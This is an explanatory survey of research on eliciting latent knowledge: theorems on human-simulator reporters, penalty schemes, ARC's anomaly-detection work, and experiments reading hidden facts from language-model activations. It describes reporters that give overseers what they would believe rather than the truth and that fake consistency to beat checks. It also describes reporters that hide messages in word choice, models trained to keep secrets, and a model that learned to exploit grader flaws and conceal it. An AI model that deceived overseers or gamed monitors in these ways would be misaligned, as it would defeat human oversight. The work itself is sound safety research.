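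To show that the agent's answer is dishonest, Friedl and colleagues also have to show that the agent believes something else. They rely on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which implies that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The theorem applies when the agent's answers affect nothing except its reward. That assumption is reasonable if people are grading answers about recorded events, but less so if the answers also determine which plan the vault carries out.

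### Perfect feedback and the evaluation simulator

The overseer might respond by using only cases where the evaluator is certain to be right. Theorem 5.2 shows that training may still produce the evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances, and the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training. Indifference here means that, for all the developers know, the strategy may produce any of these agents.

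The proof is short:

1. Take an agent that, in all circumstances, aims only to match the evaluator's verdict.
2. In training, the best guess about the verdict is always also the best guess about the truth. The policies that best match the verdict are therefore the same as the policies that best match the truth.
3. So this agent earns as much reward in training as any agent could.
4. An indifferent training strategy may therefore produce it.
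5. In circumstances where the evaluator would be wrong, the agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer instead of its own best guess.

In the code example, if the developers train only on code where the engineer's verdict is right, an AI that predicts the verdict scores as well as one that predicts whether the code works. Friedl and colleagues derive the theorem from a more general result about goals. If two goals require the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere, an indifferent strategy may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one.

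The theorem applies whether the evaluator is someone watching the footage, an operator, someone taught by AI assistants, or a team with its tools. Each of the first three proposals substitutes a better evaluator, who would be wrong in fewer circumstances. But as long as any such circumstances remain outside the training data, some version of the evaluation simulator fits all the labels. In the fourth proposal, it isn't even clear that people could use the new model to give a verdict about the diamond.

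The theorem depends largely on the assumption of indifference, that a strategy might produce any agent that performs perfectly in training. The evaluation simulator performs perfectly in training, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. The same argument would apply to the photographs of cats and dogs, which models usually learn to tell apart anyway.

The theorem also gives no estimate of how often training would go wrong. Indifference is defined by what the developers know, so a strategy can count as indifferent even if it would produce an honest reporter every time. The developers would then have an honest reporter but no proof of its honesty, which is a serious problem for an overseer who needs to rely on its answers when they can't check them.

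### What missing concepts add

Both theorems assume that the AI and the world share one set of variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. The engineer knows what it means for code to be correct, and the AI has a variable for it. So the problem of selecting the right reporter arises here, as in the original vault example, even though no concept is missing. Translating the overseer's whole vocabulary into the AI's would not solve it.

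Missing concepts make the problem harder because they cause mistakes that closer attention can't fix. An engineer who overlooks a familiar kind of fault might find it on a second reading, and an operator can point out a vulnerability that an observer forgot. But an overseer who has never conceived of the transistor effect can study the footage indefinitely and still judge it genuine.

Friedl and colleagues' main formula for the evaluator doesn't capture this kind of mistake, because it assumes that the evaluator sees only some of the facts but reasons about them with the correct model of the world. They admit this is too optimistic. In the vault, the overseer sees both the plan and the footage. If the AI's model is correct, an evaluator who applied it to the same evidence would put the chance that the diamond is safe at 0.1. To represent the overseer who says 0.9999, the diagram needs a separate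 model for the evaluator, without the transistor variable. The proof of Theorem 5.2 should still hold with this change, because it depends only on the evaluator's verdicts and not on how the evaluator reaches them.

It is less clear what happens when the AI's own model lacks one of the overseer's variables, as in the miasma example. Theorem 5.2 contrasts the evaluation simulator with an honest agent, but Friedl and colleagues leave open what honesty would mean for such a variable. Until someone settles this, the overseer can't say what the training was supposed to produce or whether the labels were enough to produce it.

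They suggest extending their work with the framework of Foxabbott and colleagues, who give an example of another way for training to fail. In it, an AI mistakes a test of honesty for a test of dangerous capabilities. The tester can see how capable the AI is and will deploy it only if it reports this truthfully. The AI believes that the tester can see only its report and wants to deploy only weak systems. It therefore always claims to be weak, even when it is strong and telling the truth would get it deployed. The tester's incentive for honesty fails because the AI is wrong about how the tester will judge it.

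A theory of ELK with different models would have to cover failures of this kind as well as missing variables. Foxabbott and colleagues name ELK as a possible application and leave the work to others.

### Strategies outside the theorem

Friedl and colleagues say their result shows that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But their formal theorem covers only strategies that are indifferent between equally capable agents. A strategy could depend only on behaviour without being indifferent if the training algorithm were known to be more likely to fit the labels in some ways than in others.

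Real training algorithms very probably do have a bias towards some of the reporters that fit the labels. Gradient descent starts from a particular network and changes it in small steps, so it doesn't pick at random from all the reporters that fit. Nobody has shown that this bias favours the direct translator, and it might favour the human simulator instead. For example, if the predictor already models people to forecast their actions, the reporter could reuse that part of the network to work out what the overseer would say.

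The overseer can also give feedback on how the reporter reaches its answers. Two reporters that agree on every training case may still use different parts of the predictor, so a method that examines the computation could reward one and penalize the other. Friedl and colleagues suggest providing this feedback with interpretability tools, which try to identify what a network's internal quantities represent. The overseer would then need some way to tell a quantity that tracks the diamond from one that tracks what people will believe about it. Christiano and colleagues likewise conclude from the failure of their four proposals that labels must be combined with a regularizer, an extra training term that can penalize one reporter more than another even when both give the same answers.

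## Whether penalties on cost and inconsistency favour the translator

With such a regularizer added, Christiano and colleagues write the training objective as

loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

The answer loss measures how poorly people rate the reporter's answers. The penalty increases with some property of the reporter itself, such as its length or running time, and λ sets the penalty's weight (0.1 in the sample code).

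If the labels contain no mistakes, the penalty alone determines whether training favours the direct translator or the human simulator, however small λ is. If mistaken labels add *m* to the translator's answer loss, its penalty must be lower than the simulator's by more than *m*/λ. The builder therefore needs a penalty that is lower for the translator whatever the predictor's internal structure.

### Length and running time

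A human simulator needs a full model of how people think the world works, plus a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. A direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the AI's terms. This suggests penalizing the reporter's complexity, for example by the sum of its squared parameters. The builder could increase the difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as which places contain diamonds. A translator for that question would need very few definitions, while a simulator would still need most of the human model.

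But the translator's definitions of human concepts can get longer as the AI's model becomes less like the human one. Suppose the overseer asks how many people are in the room. If the AI's model consists of rigid bodies, a person is fairly easy to define. If it consists of molecules, atoms or fields, each extra layer may lengthen the function that computes the number of people from the AI's variables. The simulator's length doesn't change, because it depends only on the human model, so the translator is longer than the simulator if the two models are different enough. Christiano and colleagues concede that the example is unrealistic and that the layers can't go on forever, since the physical world has only finite complexity. Still, they thought that translating from the neural networks of 2021 might already be quite complex.

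A penalty on running time has a similar rationale. The simulator does inference in the entire human Bayes net to answer even one question, while the translator can look up something the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, the answer may depend on so many of them that looking it up takes longer than reasoning like a human.

A penalty on computation favours the translator in one way that a penalty on length doesn't, because a bigger predictor also does more inference and the translator can reuse the results. For this to matter, the training questions would have to include problems that are hard to solve with human reasoning but easy for anyone who can read the predictor's results. Deciphering an encrypted message wouldn't qualify, because the predictor can't do it either. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out finding a suitable set of questions, and they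 were more hopeful about this approach than about the earlier ones. They would also settle for a reporter that doesn't always translate. If the reporter that needs the least computation used translation as just one of its shortcuts, it would at least contain a translator.

### A world made of cells

Christiano and colleagues work through an example in the Game of Life to make the comparison precise. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The AI has learned these rules and assigns probabilities to complete histories of the grid.

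The humans in this world have no concept of a cell. They see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they explain these totals in terms of objects. They have names for five kinds of object, A to E, and describe everything else as "active" or "stable". In their theory, a D has size 5 and moves diagonally, and an active region emits one on 2% of steps. In the AI's terms, a D is an exact arrangement of five live cells.

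Suppose someone asks how likely it is that there is a D at a certain place and time. Let *w* range over the histories that the AI considers possible. The two reporters compute

Translator: Σ P_AI(*w*) × (1 if the five-cell pattern is there in *w*, otherwise 0)

Simulator: Σ P_AI(*w*) × P_H(a D is there | the counts in *w*)

If unrelated activity happens to lower one block's count by five and raise its neighbour's by five, the simulator may report a D where the translator reports none.

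| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| What it must store | The exact cell pattern of each object | The human rules for how objects behave |
| What it must compute | Whether every cell in the pattern matches | Which histories of objects fit the counts |
| Growth in both if objects have *n* times as many cells | About *n* times | Less than *n* times |

Whether a penalty on length or computation favours the translator can depend on the size of the objects people care about, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the human theory and its inference procedure take 10,000 bits. A D fits in a box of 3 by 3 cells, so its pattern takes 9 bits, and the translator is far shorter. If people instead care about spaceships that fill a box of 1,000 by 1,000, one pattern can take a million bits, while the human rule ("moves diagonally") hardly changes. Checking for the pattern also takes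 a million comparisons, but human inference needn't become much slower, assuming that people who deal with larger objects also observe the world in larger blocks.

Counting the cells in a larger block takes longer too, but the predictor has to produce the counts anyway to forecast what people will see, so the simulator can use them without extra computation. A better objection is that storage grows linearly only for patterns that can't be compressed, and large patterns often consist of repeated parts and have short descriptions.

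### Reading the predictor early

The simulator depends on the predictor's forecast of the footage, which the predictor computes last. The translator can read variables that the predictor computes earlier. So the builder could penalise the reporter for all the computation used to produce what it reads, as well as for its own computation.

Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because that determines what a viewer will believe.

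A more competent robber defeats this penalty. He first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and he will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, no viewer will think the diamond has gone, even though it isn't yet settled whether he will take it. A reporter could stop as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is safe. It would then answer "safe" before the translator had an answer. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty rewards it. The saving is greatest when each further step of the predictor takes a lot of computation, so a very large predictor again favours the bad reporter.

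### Fitting only one predictor

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might test for a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, a test that would give meaningless results with a different predictor. The simulator works with any predictor that represents the footage in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter would work with.

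The justification is that someone who already knows the human model learns a lot about the AI's model from a dictionary between the two, so the translator's parameters can also help describe the predictor. Suppose the predictor takes 1,000,000 bits, the translator 300,000 and the simulator 100,000, and that the translator contains 280,000 bits of the predictor's description. The predictor and translator together then take 1,020,000 bits, less than the 1,100,000 for the predictor and simulator.

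To get round the penalty on flexibility, a simulator could store a description of the predictor it is meant to work with, make a few random checks against it, and give nonsense answers if they fail, so that it works with only that predictor. In this example the description takes a million bits, which cancels the benefit. But if the predictor takes only 1,000 bits to describe, storing the description adds almost nothing to the simulator's length, and the translator can save at most 1,000 bits by helping to describe the predictor. Such a predictor can still have an enormous number of variables, as in the Game of Life, where a few short rules govern every cell.

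A realistic predictor also needs a description of how the world starts out, including the people in it, and that description can't be short. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty favour the translator, because a simulator describes those people just as well as a translator does.

They also suggest shortening the translator. If the predictor models the world as quarks, the reporter needn't spell out which arrangements are diamonds. It could state that diamonds are rare, hard, sparkly and found in the Earth's mantle, and these few facts might be enough for a search to find the function that identifies them. But the search also has to exclude the simulator, which fits everything people believe about diamonds, and it isn't clear that any short description of the allowed functions would do that.

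In every case, the penalty on the simulator depends mainly on the human model, while the penalty on the translator can grow as the AI's model differs more from the human's. Several of these penalties should favour the translator when the two models are similar, but the breaker can choose models that are very different.

### Strange correlations

Each penalty so far applies to the reporter's answers one case at a time. The overseer could instead compare answers across many cases. Christiano and colleagues work out an example in which a simulator's answers look reasonable individually but odd together.

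A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Across the plans in question, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The footage therefore shows a diamond about 2% of the time. Some plans have a harmless-looking feature X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in the computer's memory. The AI knows that this can corrupt nearby memory, so it puts the chance of tampering at 49% when a plan has X. People can see X but don't understand what it does, so they keep their estimate of that chance at 1%.

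Given X, the AI puts the chance of a diamond on screen at about 50%, while people put it at 2%. When people do see one, the human model assigns a 50% chance each to tampering and a successful defence. The simulator takes the forecast footage from the AI and the interpretation from the human model, so over all cases with X it reports tampering 50% × 50% = 25% of the time, and a safe diamond equally often.

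| Given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |

(Multiplying out the simulator's chance of both gives about 0.25%, half the figure that Christiano and colleagues state. This makes the mismatch with 6% slightly larger.)

The simulator's answers are strongly anticorrelated because a clean picture needs only one explanation. If tampering accounts for the diamond on screen, there is no need to suppose that the vault also stopped the robber. If clean pictures were as rare as people expect, the answers would be uncorrelated. Both events would occur in 0.5% of the 2% of cases with clean pictures, which is 0.01% of all cases, or exactly the 1% × 1% expected of independent events. But clean pictures turn up 25 times as often, and for each of them the simulator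 gives one explanation or the other. The resulting anticorrelation is a sign that one model made the forecast and another interpreted it.

An overseer could look for this by asking the reporter about many cases with X and penalizing negative correlations between its answers about tampering and safety. (Where people overestimate how often the diamond will look safe, the simulator's answers are positively correlated, and the overseer would penalize that instead.) Tampering and safety may also be negatively correlated in reality, perhaps because the vault has the resources for only one of them, but the correlation would be stronger in the simulator's answers.

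A bad reporter can remove the pattern without becoming honest. It could start with the simulator's answers and, in some cases, claim both that there was tampering and that the diamond is safe. If it reports tampering 29% of the time, safety 29% of the time and both 9% of the time, the two are independent and the diamond still looks safe about half the time. The overseer sees nothing strange, although the true chance that the diamond is safe is 1%.

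To do this for every such feature, the reporter has to know in which direction people are wrong about it. Finding out might require running the predictor many times, in which case honesty could take less computation. Christiano and colleagues reply that a model of intermediate size might be enough. If the predictor is 10¹² times as large as the human model, a model only twice the size of the human one could reveal many human mistakes with negligible computation.

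According to "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", some way of cheating probably always exists, since otherwise consistency checks would be enough to establish the truth, but it is much less certain that cheating always takes little computation. Random checks make cheating harder, because the reporter must keep its answers consistent without knowing what else the overseer will ask.

### What $274,000 bought

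The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that the competition of early 2022 attracted 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000. Most proposals explored approaches the organisers had already considered. The organisers found a counterexample to each main family of proposals.

One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening. A simulator's answers, unlike a translator's, never differ between two cases with identical footage. But a reporter could also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed. If a viewer of the footage would put the chance that the diamond is safe at 70%, the reporter answers "safe" for 70% of internal states and "gone" for the rest. Its answers then differ between cases with identical footage, but the differences are unrelated to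 the diamond.

Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI, for example in guessing the predictor's internal state. A reporter could hide the information in its choice of words. If the overseer strips out such variation, the reporter could hide the information in answers that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. The organisers gave prizes only to proposals with some defence against the simpler kinds of hidden message.

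A penalty on sudden changes in the reporter's answers also seemed promising. In a series of thefts, a robber might put up a screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of video. The simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports a safe diamond, even though the tenth theft is almost the same as the ninth. The proposal fails if the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the predictor's internal state, even when it greatly changes the world being described, so an honest reporter would also have to change its answers suddenly.

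The proposal most relevant to ontology mismatch was to train a series of slightly stronger predictors and penalize only the change from each reporter to the next. The overseer would start where translation is easy and update the dictionary in small steps. But a small improvement in prediction can involve a large change in ontology. For example, a predictor that forecasts the Game of Life with objects may begin to mix in forecasts based on cells. Even if the cell-based forecasts get very little weight at first, the translator immediately needs a complete second dictionary. A reporter that keeps translating the object-based part and simulates a human for the rest may incur a smaller penalty.

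In practice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. Only one reporter would then need to detect a given theft. The approach stops working if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or for differing from the others.

### The normal reason for a picture of a diamond

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter is consistent. If a diamond is in the room at minute ten, people expect it to be there at minute eleven. A translator's answers may match this expectation because the predictor has a neuron for each of the two facts and a large weight between them, while a simulator's answers match it because the simulator searches for stories that people find coherent. The proposal was vague, as they admitted, because they couldn't say what a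 "reason" was.

By November 2022 the Alignment Research Center was working almost entirely on this idea, according to its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In the new version, researchers first explain why the predictor so often forecasts footage of a diamond in trustworthy cases. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. They then check whether the same explanation covers a new forecast. As with the replaced chair, the normal explanation fails if a robber will swap the diamond for a copy between two frames, even if the copy is perfect down to the atom.

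This method doesn't need a dictionary for all the overseer's words, but it does need a way to decide which reasons are normal. Suppose the explanation consists of separate reasons with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p_N* of producing a diamond on screen. A set *S* of reasons counts as plausibly good if

Σ *pᵢ* over *S* ≥ (1 − ε) × (*p*₁ + … + *p_N*)

where ε is larger than the share of bad reasons, such as tampering, in the training cases. If any plausibly good set fails to explain a new forecast, the overseer treats the forecast as suspicious.

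Suppose "nobody tried to steal it" accounts for 99.4% of the training cases, "the vault stopped a thief" for 0.5% and tampering for 0.1%. With ε at 0.3%, every plausibly good set includes the first two reasons, so only tampering raises an alarm. With ε at 1%, the first reason alone is plausibly good, so a successful defence looks as suspicious as tampering. An overseer who has never seen the AI's cleverest defences will have this problem at any sensible ε. Those defences are much of the reason for using the AI.

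The Alignment Research Center suggested using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and looking for the latest point where their causal histories overlap. Natural latents also rely on what several observables share. On a quiet night, or when the vault stops a thief, both sensors read normally because the diamond is safe. When someone tampers with both sensors, their histories don't overlap at the diamond. Whether the approach can work depends on what explanations turn out to be, so the researchers set it aside.

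### Explanations that nobody has to read

Since then the work has mostly been about finding explanations at all. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a progress report from 2025, gave it a measurable target, which is to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs. The report calls the belief that this is always possible the matching sampling principle. For a method given the time that *N* random runs would take, the requirement is roughly

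average squared error ≤ (variance of the network's output) / *N*

The method must also be "mechanistic", a term without a formal definition. The main idea is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough calculation puts a network's average output at 0, and the first hundred of its 2ⁿ possible inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, whereas a mechanistic method estimates 100/2ⁿ unless it has an explanation of why the other inputs should also give 1.

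Such explanations would be most valuable for rare disasters. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition separately with about three million runs in total.

The Alignment Research Center expects that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would read it and return a number, so an overseer could benefit from the AI's concepts without acquiring any of them.

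*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one member's account of the Alignment Research Center's work, reports that by 2026 the researchers had a method for simple networks with random weights that is more efficient than sampling. The center has also started a public contest to improve on that method. But a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no latent knowledge to find. For trained networks, the 2025 report described only partial progress, on a two-layer network in which only the second layer was trained.

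Someone who has only the finished network may be unable to explain it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. A family of prize proposals failed for the same reason, because they looked for signs of human simulation inside the reporter and a scrambled simulator would show none. The Alignment Research Center's plan is to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

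The same account says that detecting abnormal reasons is now "mostly on the back burner", because nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano, who came back in 2026 to lead the organisation, describes its plan in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than even odds. Overall, he sees about a 10% chance of reaching the most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete. In the comments on the post, he adds that the organisation can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

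Christiano still expects explanations to help define a training loss in terms of what causes people's observations, but he has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations seems harder. Without such a loss, an overseer with a working estimator could ask how likely an investigation of the vault would be to find something badly wrong. This would expose many thefts, but not those that no investigation could reveal. To ask about those, the overseer would still have to refer to the diamond itself rather than to evidence of it.

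## What experiments on current models show

While the Alignment Research Center has worked on explanations, other researchers have spent several years trying to read hidden facts out of large language models. In a typical experiment, they train a model to keep a secret or to answer wrongly, then measure how often a tool recovers the truth. They know the secret, so unlike the overseer of the vault, they can check the tool's answer. But in nearly all these experiments, the secret is something people can state in a few ordinary words.

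The tools read activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes these as the long lists of numbers that a model such as Claude computes between taking in words and producing them.

### Probes and tampered measurements

In 2022, Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt looked for truth in activations without using any labels. They wrote each question twice, once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, and trained a probe, which is a simple function from activations to a probability. If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities it gives to the two versions, training minimizes

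(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was about 4% more accurate on average than the models' own answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* still cites this result as evidence that models know things they don't express.

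A method without labels can't learn the labellers' mistakes, which made it attractive for ELK. But other yes-or-no features also come in consistent pairs, and Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that arbitrary ones can satisfy the formula as well as truth does. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to the text, the probe could end up tracking that opinion, which made it very close to a human simulator.

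In 2023, Mallen, Brumley, Kharchenko and Belrose built "quirky" models, which answer correctly unless the name Bob appears in the prompt and then make systematic mistakes. Linear probes on the middle layers usually tracked the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. The best method closed 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. The researchers also flagged untruthful answers by looking for abnormal internal activity, with a detector that scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

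This is encouraging for selection, because the probe had to choose between the truth and a mistaken person's answer. But the questions were about things like sums and capital cities. The model had also learned to give both answers, so both were probably easy to find in its activations.

Roger and colleagues' benchmarks for measurement tampering, also from 2023, are closer to the vault example. Each case has several measurements of an outcome, such as whether a piece of code works. When all the measurements are positive, the detector has to classify the case as one where the outcome really happened or one where something interfered with the measurements. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fell short of the best achievable score. Here too, anyone could understand both the outcome and the tampering.

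A probe predicts only the property it was trained to predict. Much of the later work replaces probes with language models that can describe activations in words. These are much closer to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues had in mind.

### Asking about another model's activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. They run a target model on some text and copy out its activations. They then give the oracle, a second copy of the same model with extra training, a prompt that contains a question and some placeholder symbols. After the oracle's second layer, they add one of the copied activations *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder:

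*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

The scaling gives every copied activation the same strength relative to *h*. The oracle learned from about a million training examples to answer questions about hidden instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after the ones the activations came from. For the smallest model, training took only 10 hours on one high-end chip.

The hardest tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models each hinted at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations. In another, a model followed a hidden side instruction, and the oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The instruction appeared in the prompt in encoded form, so the oracle might have recovered and decoded it without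 learning anything about how the model used it. The secret-word test is better evidence because the words were stored in the models' weights and did not appear in the prompts.

On one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle, which reads the model's activations, did worse than a method that only has the model finish a sentence such as "The secret is..."

An oracle could also do well by working out what text the target model was reading and answering as any reader of that text would. Researchers call this text inversion, and it resembles human simulation because the answer depends only on what an outsider could observe. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for it in two earlier tools, one of which supplied some of the oracles' training data. On six sets of factual questions, that tool averaged 64% for a Llama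 model, and the same Llama model also averaged 64% when given only the text. They then trained a network to reconstruct the text from the activations. An ordinary model answering from the reconstruction did about as well as the tool on most of the questions.

Researchers taught a target model facts about invented people to find out whose knowledge the tool was reporting. They then asked the tool about each person's country and favourite food, drink, music, sport and game.

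| What the target model learned | Tool's average accuracy | Model that saw only the text |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the person's name | 33% | 15% |
| The same attributes, shuffled between people | 3.5% | 1% |
| Invented attributes of invented people | 0% | 0% |

In the shuffled version, the tool mostly inferred attributes from the name, so its answers fit the original, stereotyped attributes better than the ones the target model had learned.

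The last row is the closest this research comes to a missing concept, because the tool's training had not included the right answers. Li and colleagues then trained the tool on a similar invented world, with more people and fewer possible answers, so that it would have the vocabulary. Its average accuracy rose to 24%. But the tool still averaged 27% when they applied it to a target model that had never learned about that world. An honest translator, which reports only what the target model has learned, would have scored 0%.

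So a reporter that lacks the vocabulary may fail completely, and one that has it may report its own knowledge. Lacking the vocabulary still isn't quite the same as being unaware of the transistor effect, because the tool had the concept of a favourite food and lacked only some names. A good reporter could have answered that the food was one it didn't recognize. The people running the test weren't missing anything either, since they had invented the names.

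Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test on activation oracles. Accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% for the open models, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles therefore seem to recover a few facts that are only in the target's weights. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that an oracle often gives an answer even when its confidence is low.

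In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make text inversion less useful during training. They had a language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that text. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Its score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

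In one test, the question was why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Given the activations from the last 50 words or word-parts, the original oracle averaged 2.10 out of 5, higher than the target model scored when answering from the full text. This is direct evidence that the oracle does more than text inversion, though 2.10 is a low score.

They also found an easy way to filter out wrong answers. An oracle guessing secret words was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked it ten times and kept only the answers that at least eight of the ten attempts agreed on, it was right 94.3% of the time, but it answered only 19.4% of the questions. This filters out random mistakes, which differ between attempts, but it wouldn't catch a human simulator, which would give the same wrong answer all ten times.

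### Descriptions that must reproduce the activations

A different kind of training avoids questions and answers altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model at Anthropic to work as a pair. The first copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation *h* into a description in words. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce *h*. The researchers adjust both copies to reduce the average of

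‖*h* − *R*(description)‖²

where *R* is the reconstructor's output. They measure success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 for a pair that always outputs the average activation and 1 for a pair that reproduces every activation exactly.

Unlike the schemes covered by the theorem about evaluation simulators, this method does not have humans judge the descriptions, so nothing in training particularly favours what an overseer would believe. However, the method starts from something like a human simulator. The verbalizer produced nonsense without a good starting point, so the researchers first trained it on guesses by Claude Opus 4.5, which read a passage and guessed what a language model must be "thinking about" where the passage stopped. Descriptions in this style explained 30–40% of the variance, and further training raised that to 60–80%.

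Some of the improvement may come from quoting more of the text, since the descriptions sometimes repeat whole sentences. They can't repeat a whole passage, because each description has fewer than 500 words or word-parts and the passages were longer.

The two copies could also develop a private code, in which words reproduce the activation but don't have their ordinary meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. But this check would miss a word that the copies consistently used with the wrong meaning. If they used "safe" to mean "looks safe to a viewer", replacing it with "secure" or the French for "safe" would give an equally good reconstruction.

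Editing a description is a better check on what it refers to. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, but a note in its instructions offered a reward for even ones. It almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, computed how the reconstructed activation changed, and made the same kind of change inside the model. The model then chose odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't specify which number to choose, so the description had apparently identified a belief the model was using. The set-up was fragile, and the original behaviour couldn't be reproduced through Anthropic's public service. In a similar experiment with a rhyme, changing the planned word from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

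The researchers also used the descriptions to look for cases where Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They took descriptions at 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them mentioned a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed suspicion in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never voiced it. Two of 50 ordinary coding conversations also counted, and both were about designing evaluations.

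A fluent description could go wrong as a human simulator does, by matching what a reader would think of the prompt, since a reader might also think that a contrived story looks like a test. Making the prompts more realistic reduced the measured suspicion, but it would have reduced a reader's suspicion too. The measure also rose when researchers pushed the model's activations towards "this is a test" without changing the prompt, which is more informative because a reader would have seen no difference. This shows that the verbalizer can detect the idea when it is present, but not how often it is present without the push, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the measure only for comparisons.

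In the most demanding test, an automated investigator had to find out why a model was misbehaving. The model had read invented documents about a University of Oxford study of flaws in the systems that grade AI answers, and had then learned to exploit those flaws and hide it. With the verbalizer's descriptions, the investigator could identify the cause without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not done reliably. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it had already absorbed the documents and might have been reporting its own knowledge, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues. This may not matter for an audit, since a copy's knowledge is good evidence about the original. A second pair, trained on activations from a later layer, mentioned specific flaws but not the general idea behind them, which is some evidence that the activations also contributed.

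The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were also more likely to be right. True claims contributed more to the reconstruction than false ones, but the difference was too noisy for checking a single claim. All of these results are about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. Nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about what the model believes.

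### What the descriptions leave out

In all these cases the hidden fact had a familiar name, such as a rhyme, a reward or a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do consider information that can't be put into words, such as a secret trigger for bad behaviour that other tools can detect but the model can't describe. They call the concern speculative, and it hadn't been an obstacle in their audits. But when an audit succeeds because a description names the problem, that success can't show how many other problems are impossible to describe.

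The reconstruction error could help, because it measures how much a description leaves out. If descriptions explain 70% of the variance, the overseer knows that something is missing, but not what. The size of the gap is a poor guide to its importance, though. The transistor effect might account for a tiny part of the activation and still determine whether the diamond is in the vault. A description that omitted it would score almost as well as one that included it.

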